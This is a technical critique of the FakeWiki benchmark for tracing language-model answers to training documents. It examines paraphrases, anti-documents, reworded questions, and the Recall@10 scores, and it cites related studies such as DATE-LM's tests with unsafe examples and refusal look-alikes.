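
Until someone does this, the effect on the scores is hard to estimate. It may be small, because a method that finds the original article or a paraphrase succeeds anyway. A false success occurs only if a method misses every real source and still ranks the article about bookbinding in its top ten. This could happen when the query is the answer alone. An encoder that places "rapeseed oil" near "colza" might retrieve the bookbinding article, which FakeWiki would count as a success. The documents may do more harm as training examples for the ranking model,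 which learns to treat them as correct.

### One correct source or several

FakeWiki accepts any version of an article as the source, so its score applies to the whole group of versions rather than to any one of them. A method that always ranks the original first and leaves the paraphrase out of its top ten gets 100 percent, and so does a method that does the reverse. Because the target model trained on every version, even a perfect score can't show which one the model learned the fact from.

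This is acceptable to a fact-checker, but it matters to a newspaper whose investigation another website has rewritten. If a model trained on both versions, a tracing method could list the website, omit the newspaper, and still get full credit.

Accepting only one document would be worse, as *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, October 2026) found for systems that answer questions about long documents, such as financial reports with charts. These systems can use the documents when they answer, so this is not training data attribution, but the benchmarks have the same scoring problem. Each question has a marked location for the answer, and any other location usually counts as wrong. One question was what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The marked location is a chart on page 7, but the same figure, 92 percent, also appears in the text of that page and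 in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

Yuan and colleagues looked for such copies in two benchmarks. In one, 19.5 percent of 154 test questions had a copy outside the marked location. In the other, 28.1 percent of 196 questions had an unmarked passage or image that was enough to establish a required fact. Claude, a language model from Anthropic, labeled the questions, and two people independently checked 60 of them. They found some copies that Claude had missed, which suggests the true rates are around a third, although this correction rests on very few questions.

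Four search methods were scored twice on the 46 questions with a copy on another page. They included ColPali and ColQwen2, which compare images of the pages, and E5, a dense retrieval model for text.

| Method | First result correct, marked page only | First result correct, any page with the fact |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 19.6% | 43.5% |
| E5 | 19.6% | 39.1% |
| ColPali | 37.0% | 54.3% |
| ColQwen2 | 43.5% | 56.5% |

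ColQwen2 appears more than twice as good as BM25 when only the marked page is accepted, but its lead shrinks from 24 points to 13 when copies also count. Across all 208 questions, many of which have no copies, counting copies changed each method's score by only 3 to 5 points, so the problem is serious mainly where facts are repeated. Every question in FakeWiki is about repeated facts, because the researchers repeated them on purpose.

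Rankings also changed when Yuan and colleagues rescored the citations of 91 published systems and gave credit for citing an equivalent passage. Among the 65 systems that had done reasonably well under the original rule, 11.4 percent of pairs switched order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th, and a fine-tuned Qwen model with 14 billion parameters rose from 20th to 4th. The original rule had favored systems that cited many passages, because citing every copy was the safest way to include the marked one.

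FakeWiki's rule avoids these errors, but Yuan and colleagues are stricter about what counts as a copy. They require a location to establish the required fact by itself, with the same entity and value. The footnote about colza and the Quennard Lamp would qualify, but the article about the Marrowby Stitch would not. This standard may be hard to apply automatically. When two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights judged whether a passage established a fact, their precision against human reviewers was 0.78 and 0.65, and their recall was 0.58 and 0.87. A check of FakeWiki's variants should therefore use a stronger model or include a sample judged by people. FakeWiki's documents are at least plain text, which is easier to judge than a chart.

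The same study shows why removing one copy reveals so little. Yuan and colleagues covered the marked location with a gray box, or masked its text, and asked the question again. When the input contained another copy, 76 to 94 percent of the correct answers from four models stayed correct. When they covered every known copy, 20 to 53 percent did. For 41 to 56 percent of the correct answers, hiding the marked location left the answer correct, but hiding all the copies made it wrong. Covering every copy shows that the answer depended on the fact being in the document, but Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show which copy the model read.

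An attribution method could respond by dividing the credit. The more exact version of the Data Shapley method does this for copies that occur in the same training step. Let $g_r$ and $g_d$ be the gradients of the loss on the response and on document $d$, $\eta$ the learning rate, $B$ the batch of documents used in the step, and $H_r$ the curvature of the loss on the response. With the sign chosen so that a positive number means a helpful document, the credit for $d$ is

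$$\eta\,g_r\cdot g_d-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_d^{\top}H_r\sum_{d'\in B}g_{d'}$$

The first term is the TracIn score for the step. The second grows when other documents in the batch push the weights in the same direction. In a model with one weight, where all gradients and the curvature equal 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, a document alone in its batch scores $0.1-0.005=0.095$. If the batch consists of five identical copies, each scores $0.1-0.025=0.075$. The sum does not include copies in other batches.

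FakeWiki's score doesn't measure whether a method divides credit correctly among an article and its paraphrases, though equal credit seems fair for identical copies. Testing whether a method finds the version the model learned from would require a different training setup. Researchers could train the target model on only one randomly chosen version of each article, then check whether the method ranks that version above the others.

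## Anti-documents, which keep the topic but lose the answer

An anti-document is a minimally edited copy of an article that keeps the topic and nearly all the wording but no longer answers FakeWiki's five questions about the article. Anti-documents complement paraphrases, which test whether a method still finds a fact when the wording around it changes. A method that matches documents by the name "Quennard Lamp" will rank the original article and its anti-document about equally, although only the original supports the answer "rapeseed oil."

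### Rules for the edit

Li and colleagues gave a language model each article with its five questions and answers. They told it to change or delete text until a reader could not answer any of the five correctly. The model had to leave the name of the main topic unchanged, keep as much of the original wording as possible, and add no unrelated information.

Suppose the five questions about the Quennard Lamp ask who designed it, what color its glass was, which fuel it burned after 1893, when the tower fell, and which building houses the lens. An anti-document could then read:

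> The Quennard Lamp was a fog signal in the harbor town of Ostrevik. A glassmaker designed it in 1874 and set a ring of colored glass around the flame so pilots could tell it from the white lamps of the fishing boats. It burned whale oil until a shortage in 1893. A storm brought down the tower, and the town keeps the lens.

This version has 64 words and the original has 81. In a longer article, removing five short answers would change a smaller share of the text.

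Anti-documents stay in the candidate corpus during the test. A method can rank them anywhere, but they never count as correct. Li and colleagues also use them as wrong examples when they train their own ranking model.

### Other kinds of wrong document

A benchmark can include several kinds of wrong document. The examples below are for the question about the lamp's fuel.

| Wrong document | Example | How researchers obtain it |
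|---|---|---|
| Random distractor | An article about an invented chess opening | They draw any other article |
| Hard negative found by search | The biography of the botanist Odile Quennard | They take a wrong document that a search method ranks highly |
| Contradicting document | A guidebook that gives the fuel after 1893 as kerosene | They write or find a text with a rival answer |
| Anti-document | The edited lamp article above | They edit the source until it no longer answers |

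Random distractors are too easy, because any method that matches names can rule them out. Hard negatives are more useful, but they differ from the source in many ways. A method could rank the biography below the lamp article because the biography doesn't name the fuel, because it lacks the word "lamp", or because it covers a different subject. Search can also turn up a real source that nobody has labeled, such as the harbor history that calls the fuel colza.

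An anti-document is identical to its source apart from the edits, so any difference in score must come from them. It doesn't have to contradict the source. The version above names no fuel for the years after 1893, whereas the guidebook names the wrong one. But Li and colleagues allow both deletions and changes, so some of their anti-documents may also be contradicting documents.

### Distractor sentences and contrast sets

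*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) used similar edits to test systems that answer questions about a given paragraph. To each paragraph, it added one sentence that looked like an answer but wasn't. One question was which city Tesla moved to in 1880. The paragraph gave the answer, Prague, and the added sentence was "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."

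To make such sentences, a program replaced names, numbers and some other words in the question, attached a fake answer of the right type, and turned the result into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and discarded any sentence that conflicted with the true answer. The researchers tested each system on whichever approved sentence lowered its score most. Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap between the given and the correct answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4 percent. Across four of the systems, 96.6 percent of wrong answers came from the added sentence. People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 89.2 when the researchers added a randomly chosen approved sentence.

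Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability, where a system treats two texts as equivalent even though a small difference changes the meaning. Anti-documents test for the same weakness by removing the true answer, whereas Jia and Liang left it in place and added a decoy.

Contrast sets are more similar to anti-documents. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that test creators make small changes to some of their items that alter the correct answer. Each original item and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on that set only if it gets every item right. One of their ten datasets was DROP, a reading test that requires counting and arithmetic. A then-leading system scored 79.9 on the original DROP questions and 54.2 on the edited ones, and was consistent on only 39.0 percent of the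 sets. The edits had not simply made the items confusing, since the researchers scored only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items in the four datasets where they tested themselves.

An article and its anti-document form a contrast set of two, in which the edit changes the correct label from "source" to "not a source." Gardner and colleagues had experts write the edits for their contrast sets by hand, usually in one to three minutes each. They doubted that a program could write them, because changing the correct answer usually requires a model that can already perform the task. That objection is weaker now that language models can edit an encyclopedia article competently, but it is still a reason to check their edits.

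They also kept contrast sets out of the training data, while Li and colleagues train their ranking model on anti-documents. Jia and Liang found a risk in training on altered text. They retrained one system on paragraphs with added sentences, and its score on the altered test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the same system scored 39.2. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence and certain fake answers.

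### Four lamp documents in order

The table below ranks four documents for the question "Which fuel did the Quennard Lamp burn after 1893?" together with the answer "Rapeseed oil." The BM25 scores use the word weights from the earlier example and assume articles of average length. The dense retriever's order is a guess based on how such methods work.

| Document | Correct in FakeWiki? | BM25 score | Dense retriever | Ideal tracer of support |
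|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | yes | 26.9 | near the top | tied for first |
| Paraphrase | yes | about the same | near the top | tied for first |
| Anti-document | no | 18.3 | near the top | with the unrelated articles |
| Retro-generated article on bookbinding | yes | 0 | far below | with the unrelated articles |

BM25 correctly ranks the anti-document below the original. Of the 8.6 points between them, 6.6 come from the word "rapeseed," which the editor removed. So the ranking comes from matching the answer's words, not from checking what the lamp burned or when. If the query contains only the question, the original scores 16.3 and the anti-document 15.4, and the remaining difference comes from the word "after." The anti-document also scores far above the harbor history, a real source that got 7.1 points.

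This is a weakness in anti-documents made by deletion. Removing a fact usually removes the answer's words too, and a word matcher can detect their absence. An edit that swaps two facts is harder to detect:

> It burned rapeseed oil until 1893, when the harbor board switched it to whale oil after a shortage.

This sentence contains exactly the same words as the original, so BM25 gives both articles a score of 26.9. Li and colleagues allow the swap in their instructions, because a reader of the new version would answer the question incorrectly. They do not report how many edits delete facts and how many change them, so it is unclear how often a word matcher could use this cue.

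The ideal tracer and FakeWiki differ on the bookbinding article, which mentions colza but never connects it to the lamp. A tracer that measures influence might give the anti-document some credit. If the target model trained on it, the repeated link between the lamp and the word "oil" could have made "rapeseed oil" slightly more probable.

### Do look-alikes mislead text search?

The closest large test of edited pairs concerns ordinary search. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) took documents that support a claim and had a language model, Llama 3.3, rewrite only the supporting passage so that it supported the opposite. For example, the model changed a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" to say that it "often remains elevated." This produced 63,372 pairs. The table shows how often each method scored the original above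 its edited copy for a query on the topic. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Characters changed | BM25 | Qwen3 (dense) | Jina (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 2% | 83.9% | 58.1% | 56.3% |
| More than 25% | 61.4% | 60.5% | 55.2% |
| All pairs | 68.8% | 56.0% | 52.2% |

The dense retrievers could barely tell a document from its negation. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, a 2026 study of search over tables, reports the same pattern. Its dense retrievers reliably found the right group of similar tables but often did little better than chance at picking the one with the answer.

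BM25's score changes whenever an edit adds or removes a query word or changes the document's length, so its advantage doesn't mean that it detects contradictions. Negating a sentence often makes it longer, and BM25 slightly lowers the score of longer documents, which might partly explain why it scores the originals higher. Deleting facts has the opposite effect because it makes the anti-document shorter.

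Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, examined what dense retrievers respond to instead of the answer. They built pairs of documents for 250 questions, using Wikipedia text with labeled facts. In the test most like FakeWiki's, the two documents differed only in their first sentence, which contained both the subject and the answer in one document and only the subject in the other. Most retrievers tended to score the document with the answer higher. The original Contriever, which was not trained on questions matched with relevant passages, tended to score it lower. FakeWiki's baselines also include the Contriever family.

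The retrievers also gave higher scores to documents that spelled a name exactly as the question did. A question about "Seyhun" matched a document about "Seyhun" better than one about "Houshang Seyhoun," although both gave his date of birth. FakeWiki's editing rules keep the topic's name unchanged, so an anti-document could outrank a paraphrase that uses a different form of the name.

In their most extreme test, Fayyaz and colleagues combined several such preferences. One document repeated the subject's name twice and then gave a sentence about the subject without the answer. The other had the answer in a sentence surrounded by eight unrelated ones. None of the eight retrievers chose the document with the answer in more than 8.0 percent of the pairs, and the original Contriever did so in 0.4 percent. These figures probably overstate the danger from anti-documents, which don't repeat names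 unnaturally and are almost as long as their sources.

### Refusals that look like unsafe examples

These search methods never examine a target model, but DATE-LM includes a look-alike test for methods that do. The task is to find a few unsafe examples mixed into 10,000 ordinary conversations. Jiao and colleagues ran it with three separate sets, of 97, 66 and 70 unsafe examples. In a harder version, they added 66, 121 and 100 safe look-alikes, respectively, in which a user makes a harmful request and the model refuses. One unsafe example gives instructions for spreading denial of the Rwandan genocide. In one look-alike, the user asks how to treat women as the Taliban does, and the model declines to help.

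The table gives each method's area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the three sets. This score is 1 if a method ranks every unsafe example above everything else, and below 0.01 on average for a random order. The first three methods used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights as the target model. The last two are separate language models that their developers trained to recognize harmful content.

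| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of hidden states | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Similarity of gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS (gradients) | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Wildguard classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |

Without look-alikes, comparing hidden states seemed nearly perfect and beat both classifiers. Much of that success evidently came from recognizing harmful requests in general, regardless of the response.

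A baseline for judging the 0.585 is a method that separates harmful requests from ordinary conversations but cannot tell compliance from refusal. It would score roughly the share of unsafe examples among the harmful requests, which is 0.60, 0.35 and 0.41 for the three sets. The hidden-state method scored 0.60, 0.64 and 0.51, so it had almost no ability to tell compliance from refusal on the first set, but some on the other two.

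The gradient methods got worse in some cases, but LESS improved on the second set, from 0.615 to 0.744. The target model had trained on the refusals in the harder version, which also changed its gradients and may explain the improvement.

The comparison with Wildguard is also somewhat unfair to the attribution methods. Its developers trained it to distinguish harmful from harmless content, and the paper that introduced it also supplied the second set of unsafe examples. It cannot trace an answer to a document. The nearest equivalent for facts is a model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim, like the one Goo and colleagues used to confirm replacement citations. DATE-LM's look-alikes are separate conversations, not edited copies of the unsafe ones, so they match less closely than an article and its anti-document do. Even so, the test shows how far a score can fall once the corpus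 contains a few dozen well-chosen wrong examples.

### An altered fact is a rival fact

If the target model also trains on the anti-document, it could learn a wrong answer from an altered fact but not from a deleted one. For example, after the swap of whale oil and rapeseed oil, the model could learn that the lamp burned whale oil after 1893. If the model then gives that answer, the anti-document supports it and may have caused it. FakeWiki would still count only the original article and its rewritten versions as correct, so a method that ranked the anti-document first would get no credit even if it had identified the true source.

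The target models may well have trained on anti-documents. Their training text included "constructed variants," and Li and colleagues list anti-documents as one of three families of variants. However, "constructed variants" could mean only the versions that preserve the facts.

Models can learn altered facts. In the factual part of DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues replaced answers such as "Microsoft" with "Google" in half of the training examples for a selected group of answers. Llama 3.1 8B then gave the altered answer to 43.6 percent of the test questions and the true answer to 37.2 percent. The effect in FakeWiki is probably smaller, because the original article states the true fact, the paraphrase usually does too, and only one anti-document might state a false one.

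Benchmark designers would solve this problem by leaving anti-documents out of the target models' training text and adding them to the candidate corpus only for the test. An anti-document could then neither support a correct answer nor have influenced it, so ranking it highly would be a mistake under either meaning of attribution.

### Edits that nobody checked

An edit can also fail to remove the answer. If the model removed "rapeseed" from one sentence but missed a later mention of the lamp's "rapeseed smoke," the anti-document would still support the answer, and FakeWiki would count a real source as wrong. Li and colleagues report no check for this.

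Abrishamchian and colleagues used a language model to check each edit on three points: whether the document had stopped supporting the original claim, whether it now supported the opposite, and whether the surrounding text was intact. They then had a different model, Gemma 4, judge all the edits that had passed, and it confirmed all three points for only 78 percent. Two people also rated 120 pairs. One found that the edited document no longer supported the original claim in 88 percent of them, and the other in 58 percent. The researchers deliberately included many doubtful pairs in this sample, so these rates are probably lower than for the whole collection. The raters' disagreement suggests that it is often hard to decide whether some support remains.

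FakeWiki's edits may be more reliable, because the articles are short and the editor is given the exact questions. But the editor has to remove five facts at once. If each removal succeeded independently 95 percent of the time, all five would succeed in about 77 percent of articles.

### Why Recall@10 barely registers an anti-document

Even perfect anti-documents would have little effect on FakeWiki's main score, Recall@10. A method that ranks the anti-document first and the original second gets the same credit as one that ranks them the other way around, although the first method has failed the test the anti-document was meant to provide.

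Assume that each article has one anti-document, and let $b$ be the best correct source's rank without that anti-document in the corpus. Ranking the anti-document above the source moves the source to $b+1$. This turns a success into a failure only if $b=10$, because a source originally ranked 1 to 9 stays in the top 10.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that this rarely matters. For TinyLlama's responses to the ordinary questions, one SBERT encoder, given the question and response as its query, ranked a correct source in the top five for 72.2 percent of questions and in the top ten for 77.1 percent. Ranks six to ten therefore account for 4.9 percent of questions, or about 1 percent per rank. Even if every anti-document outranked its source, removing each question's own anti-document would raise Recall@10 by only about one point. Anti-documents of other articles also take up places, but so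 would any similar text.

Recall@1 is more sensitive, because a single anti-document in first place causes a failure. The same encoder ranked a correct source first for 57.0 percent of questions. For another 20.1 percent, a wrong document came first and a correct source was somewhere in the next nine places. Li and colleagues do not report how often anti-documents outranked sources, so the wrong document could have been the article's anti-document in nearly all of these cases or in hardly any.

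They could calculate this from the scores they already have. For each test case $i$ with a correct answer, let $D_i$ be the original article and $A_i$ its anti-document. The share of cases in which a method scores the original higher is

$$W=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}}\mathbf{1}\{\phi(r_i,q_i,D_i)>\phi(r_i,q_i,A_i)\}$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of these cases and $\phi$ is the method's score for a document, given the response $r_i$ and the question $q_i$. Guessing would give 50 percent. A stricter version, following Gardner and colleagues, would give credit for an article only if the original scored higher on all five questions.

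A ranking model could still do well on this measure by learning to rank documents lower when they contain vague phrases such as "a glassmaker" or "colored glass," which editing tends to leave behind. Control questions about facts that survived the edit would reveal this. For example, the lamp article and its anti-document both name Ostrevik as the town where the lamp stood, so a method that looks for the fact itself should rank both highly for a question about the town.

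## Questions reworded to hide the match

Paraphrases and anti-documents change the candidate corpus, but a plain question usually still names its article's topic. The name in "Which fuel did the Quennard Lamp burn after 1893?" narrows thousands of documents to the original article, its paraphrase and its anti-document. A method that only looks up "Quennard" would put all three in its top ten and get full marks, because the two correct documents are among them. A benchmark has to change the question too if it is to test whether a method can find the source without the name.

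Li and colleagues asked the target models each question in its plain form and in four reworded forms. They took the idea from jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model past its safety rules, and applied it to harmless questions.

### What each rewording removes

The examples in this table are made up for illustration.

| Condition | The lamp question, reworded | Cue it removes | Cue it leaves |
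|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | "Which biscuit did the Tuesday Umbrella fold after 1893?" plus a list of what the odd words stand for | Most key words, often including the name | Numbers and small words; the originals, for anyone who has the list |
| Role-play frame | A historian's memo containing the plain question | None, though it adds words about the role | The whole question |
| Unrelated filler | Some remarks about clouds, then the plain question | None, though it adds words about other things | The whole question |
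| Indirect rewriting | A riddle about an old light that changed its diet late in its century | The exact wording, and perhaps the name | The general subject |

Role-play and filler leave the name in the question, so a method that matches words can still use the shortcut. Adding words to a BM25 query never lowers an article's score, though it can raise the scores of other articles. An auditor could also ask a language model to remove the role-play or filler before searching.

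The other two conditions do change the name, but they may also make the question unanswerable. In word substitution, a language model replaces at least half of the key nouns, verbs and adjectives with unrelated words and records the replacements. It is unclear from the paper whether the target model received this list. Without it, no one could tell that "the Tuesday Umbrella" refers to a lamp.

For indirect rewriting, a language model turns the question into something like a satire, a legal analysis or a riddle. The model is given only the question, not the article. If it drops the name "Quennard Lamp," it can't substitute a description such as "the green fog light at Ostrevik," because those details aren't in the question. The rewritten question may then fit several articles or none in particular, in which case even a careful reader with the whole corpus couldn't answer it. If the model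 keeps the name, the question can still be matched to the article by that name. Li and colleagues do not report how often either happens.

### How text search fares

The table gives Recall@10 averaged over the nine target models. The "best baseline" column uses the highest-scoring of the eleven baselines for each model and condition. The other two columns give results for one encoder, SBERT-MiniLM, searching with the model's response alone and with the question and response together.

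| Condition | Best baseline | MiniLM, response only | MiniLM, question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 55.7 | 18.4 | 54.0 |
| Word substitution | 39.1 | 38.6 | 12.9 |
| Role-play frame | 42.9 | 17.6 | 37.2 |
| Unrelated filler | 36.7 | 24.6 | 35.6 |
| Indirect rewriting | 12.0 | 9.0 | 10.6 |

The first column overstates how well text search does, because it shows the score of whichever method turned out best. An auditor who had chosen MiniLM with question and response, a sensible choice given the plain questions, would have scored 12.9 under word substitution instead of 39.1.

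The plain score is only 55.7, which is a little surprising because most plain questions presumably name their article. One reason may be that nearly all the baselines are dense retrievers. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) found that DPR, an early dense retriever, did well on common names but quickly got worse on rarer ones, while BM25, a word matcher, was less sensitive to rarity. The names here are invented, so the plain score probably understates how well a word matcher would do from the name alone.

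The model's response also affects the score. With question and response as its query, MiniLM scored 77.1 on TinyLlama and 28.9 on Llama 3.1 8B. The encoder and the plain questions were the same, so the difference must come from the two models' responses. A long or rambling response could easily outweigh a 20-word question in the query.

Filler seems to do most of its harm in the search step. When the query was the response alone, search worked better on average with filler than without it, so filler had not made the responses less useful as queries. But MiniLM lost 18 points when the query included the question, and another encoder, SBERT-MPNet, lost 30, falling from 51.6 to 21.4. Both searched with the same responses, so the gap between them must come from how they handle the text.

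The position of the filler may explain some of this. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted irrelevant text into documents and measured how similar each document's vector was to the original. For models with the most common way of encoding word order, inserting text a fifth as long as the document gave a cosine similarity of 0.885 when the text was at the start and 0.963 when it was at the end. They tested documents rather than queries, but FakeWiki's filler also comes first and can be longer than the question.

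Newer encoders may not solve the problem. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) found that encoders built on large language models handle misspelled queries better than older ones do, but still retrieve less accurately when query words are replaced with synonyms. FakeWiki's substitutes may be harder still, because they aren't synonyms.

### Why the response alone can be the better query

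On plain questions, adding the question to the query helped in 34 of the 36 combinations of four off-the-shelf encoders and nine target models. But under word substitution, it hurt in 35 of the 36. For Qwen3-8B, the BGE encoder scored 43.0 with the response alone and 16.6 with the question added.

The simplest explanation is that the search used the reworded question. Li and colleagues write that this kind of search uses "the original question," but that is hard to reconcile with the scores. The plain question names the topic, so adding it to the response should have helped, as it did in the plain condition. The substituted words pull the query toward biscuits and umbrellas.

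This pull can be strong enough to change which article ranks first. Suppose the vectors of the response and the reworded question are at right angles, and the encoder's vector for the two together points halfway between them. The lamp article has a cosine of 0.80 with the response and 0 with the question, while an article about umbrellas has 0 with the response and 0.85 with the question. Searching with the response alone gives 0.80 for the lamp article and 0 for the umbrella article. Searching with both gives each article the sum of its two cosines divided by $\sqrt{2}$, which is 0.57 for the lamp article and 0.60 for the umbrella article.

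This explains why including the question hurts the search, but not why the response became so much more useful. The score for searching with the response alone rose from 18.4 to 38.6, which can only come from a change in the responses. The largest rise was for Qwen2.5-7B, where MiniLM went from 7.3 to 59.2. It is hard to tell which article a bare answer like "Rapeseed oil" came from. But a model given a coded question and the list of substitutions might first decode the question and write out "the Quennard Lamp" in full, which would put the rare name back into the query. Li and colleagues mention "residual lexical overlap" in the responses when they explain why these searches sometimes beat their own ranking model. If models did decode the questions this way, word substitution often moved the name from the question into the response instead of removing it.

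### When the model no longer answers

Rewording therefore changes both the text that the method searches with and the response whose source it has to find. The changed response can make the test invalid if the model no longer answers the question. Suppose the riddle about the old light leads the model to write a paragraph on the passage of time. No article in the corpus supplied that paragraph, but FakeWiki still counts the lamp article as the correct source and records a failure when the method doesn't find it.

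Let $a$ be the share of responses that answer the question correctly, $h$ the method's success rate on those, and $w$ its success rate on the rest. The reported score is

$$R=a\,h+(1-a)\,w$$

The made-up values below roughly reproduce the actual fall from 55.7 to 12.0 in two opposite ways.

| Scenario | Correct answers ($a$) | Success on correct answers ($h$) | Success on other responses ($w$) | Recall@10 |
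|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 80% | 65% | 20% | 56% |
| Indirect questions, the model fails | 10% | 65% | 6% | 12% |
| Indirect questions, the search fails | 80% | 10% | 20% | 12% |

The method traces real answers exactly as well as before in the second row, but has nearly stopped working in the third. The published scores are consistent with either row, because they were reported without accuracy figures or a filter for correct answers.

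Other evidence suggests that the models' failures are part of the explanation. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a model with 410 million weights on invented facts written only as statements. The model then completed "The capital of X is" correctly for 98.3 percent of the countries, but completed a list entry ending in "Capital of X:" correctly for only 0.2 percent. Replacing the colon with "is" raised accuracy on the list entry to 81.4 percent, so a model can learn a fact and still fail to produce it because of one word in the prompt.

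FakeWiki's target models should be less brittle, since they are chat models that have already seen many kinds of request. When Jang and colleagues first trained the same model on other facts in five forms, including questions and dialogues, it got 97.0 percent on the list entries. They also put 30 tokens of unrelated text before each request, which did not change which requests worked. This result fits the evidence that FakeWiki's filler mainly disturbs the search.

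Indirect questions are more worrying, because the model may have to identify the topic before it can recall the fact. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned four models on invented facts and asked questions that required combining two of them. All four recalled the single facts perfectly but combined them no better than chance unless they wrote out their reasoning. Two of the four, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, are about the size of FakeWiki's larger targets. The comparison isn't exact, because the study's models learned the facts separately, whereas a FakeWiki article often contains both the description of a thing and the fact about it. A chat model may also reason in writing without being told to.

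For real facts, the effect appears to be milder. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, had GPT-4o rewrite 100 multiple-choice exam questions to describe the key people or things instead of naming them. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5 to 54.5 percent, though GPT-4o's did not fall. The test was small, and the models could choose from listed answers, unlike the models tested on FakeWiki.

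Responses that contain no traceable answer probably account for a good deal of the drop to 12.0 on indirect questions. The score for searching with the response alone also fell by half on these questions, from 18.4 to 9.0, as expected if many responses were off topic. But a correct two-word answer is also a poor query, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the drop comes from responses with no traceable answer.

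### A cleaner test

The first fix is to score only correct answers, as FTRACE does with newly learned facts. Akyürek and colleagues point out that this should make their task easier than ordinary search. Chang and colleagues were less strict but limited the number of test facts that all their models got wrong.

Grading FakeWiki's responses would take about 159,000 judgments, one for each of 3,535 test questions under five conditions and for nine models. The reference answers have at most five words, so a language model could do most of this grading reliably. *OmniTrace* (2026) traces answers to parts of a model's input, not to its training data. It used a language model to grade much longer answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect, then selected correctly answered questions for one of its tests. Only 24 to 54 percent of its three models' answers were fully correct, so a filter like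 this can remove many questions.

Filtering the plain and reworded questions separately would create a new bias, because the questions a model can still answer when reworded are probably the easy ones. A fair comparison would use only questions the model answers correctly in both forms. If that left a tenth of the test questions, or about 350, a score near 50 percent would have a margin of error of roughly 5 points for each model, which is small enough to detect drops as large as the reported ones.

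The second repair is to vary the response and the search text separately. Let $R(x,y)$ be the score when question form $x$ produced the response and the method searches with that response and question form $y$, where $p$ means plain and $w$ means reworded. FakeWiki measures $R(p,p)$ and, if the search did use the reworded questions, $R(w,w)$. The total loss splits into two parts:

$$R(p,p)-R(w,w)=\big[R(p,p)-R(p,w)\big]+\big[R(p,w)-R(w,w)\big]$$

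The first bracket is the effect of rewording on the search with the response held fixed, and the second is the effect of the changed response with the search text held fixed. Going through $R(w,p)$ instead can give a different split, so it would be worth reporting both. Li and colleagues already have everything they need for the two missing combinations, so this requires no new training or responses.

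A search that uses only the plain question would be a useful addition to the eleven baselines. Because it would not use the model's response, its score would show how much of the plain score comes from the name.

A benchmark that drops wrong answers ignores auditors who are investigating a false claim. FakeWiki's current rule doesn't help them either, because it gives credit for finding the article that contradicts the claim. When nothing in the corpus supports a response, the right output is "no source found." Recall@10 can't reward that output, since every method has to return ten documents. Benchmark designers could keep these responses in a separate test and score how often a method correctly declines to name a source.

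## What the FakeWiki scores show

Li and colleagues built two attribution methods for FakeWiki. ScoringModel is a small neural network that learns from examples which documents belong to which responses. SteerFuse needs no examples and adds a signal from inside the target model to an ordinary text search. Averaged over nine target models and five forms of question, Recall@10 is 52.2 for ScoringModel, 42.3 for SteerFuse and 37.3 for the best of the eleven baselines.

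These leads are weaker evidence of tracing than they appear. On plain questions, ScoringModel seems to work mainly as a trained text search. Several baselines also seem to be scored by a stricter definition of recall than the two new methods.

### ScoringModel

ScoringModel starts by turning each response and each document into a list of numbers, its features. Li and colleagues tried three versions:

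- **Hidden states:** the target model's final-layer vectors, averaged over all tokens of the text.
- **Text embeddings:** vectors from the SBERT encoder MiniLM, computed from the question and response together on one side and from the document on the other.
- **Joined features:** both lists, end to end.

They describe choosing one version for each target model, whichever did best on plain questions that they had set aside for this purpose.

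A small network then processes the features $x$ of either side:

$$f(x)=W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1x)$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is a vector of 512 numbers, which the program scales to length one. The score $s(r,d)$ of document $d$ for response $r$ is the cosine between the outputs for $r$ and $d$. With text embeddings, the network has about 1.8 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in the smallest target model.

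The network learns from a contrastive loss called InfoNCE, which rewards it for scoring a correct document above wrong ones. For a response $r$, a correct document $d^+$ and a set $N$ of wrong documents, its standard form is

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\ln\frac{e^{s(r,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(r,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_{d^-\in N}e^{s(r,d^-)/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$, called the temperature, is 0.05 here, so small differences in score change the loss a lot. Suppose the lamp article scores 0.80 for "rapeseed oil" and the only wrong document is its anti-document, which scores 0.75. The fraction is then 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If training lowers the anti-document's score to 0.60, the fraction rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02.

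The wrong documents are anti-documents, the sources of the other responses in the same training batch of 128, and any others that a text search ranks highly. The correct documents are all the versions that FakeWiki counts as sources, including retro-generated articles like the one on bookbinding.

Li and colleagues trained ScoringModel only on responses to plain questions, so its scores on reworded questions measure whether what it learned carries over to new wording as well as new articles.

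### SteerFuse

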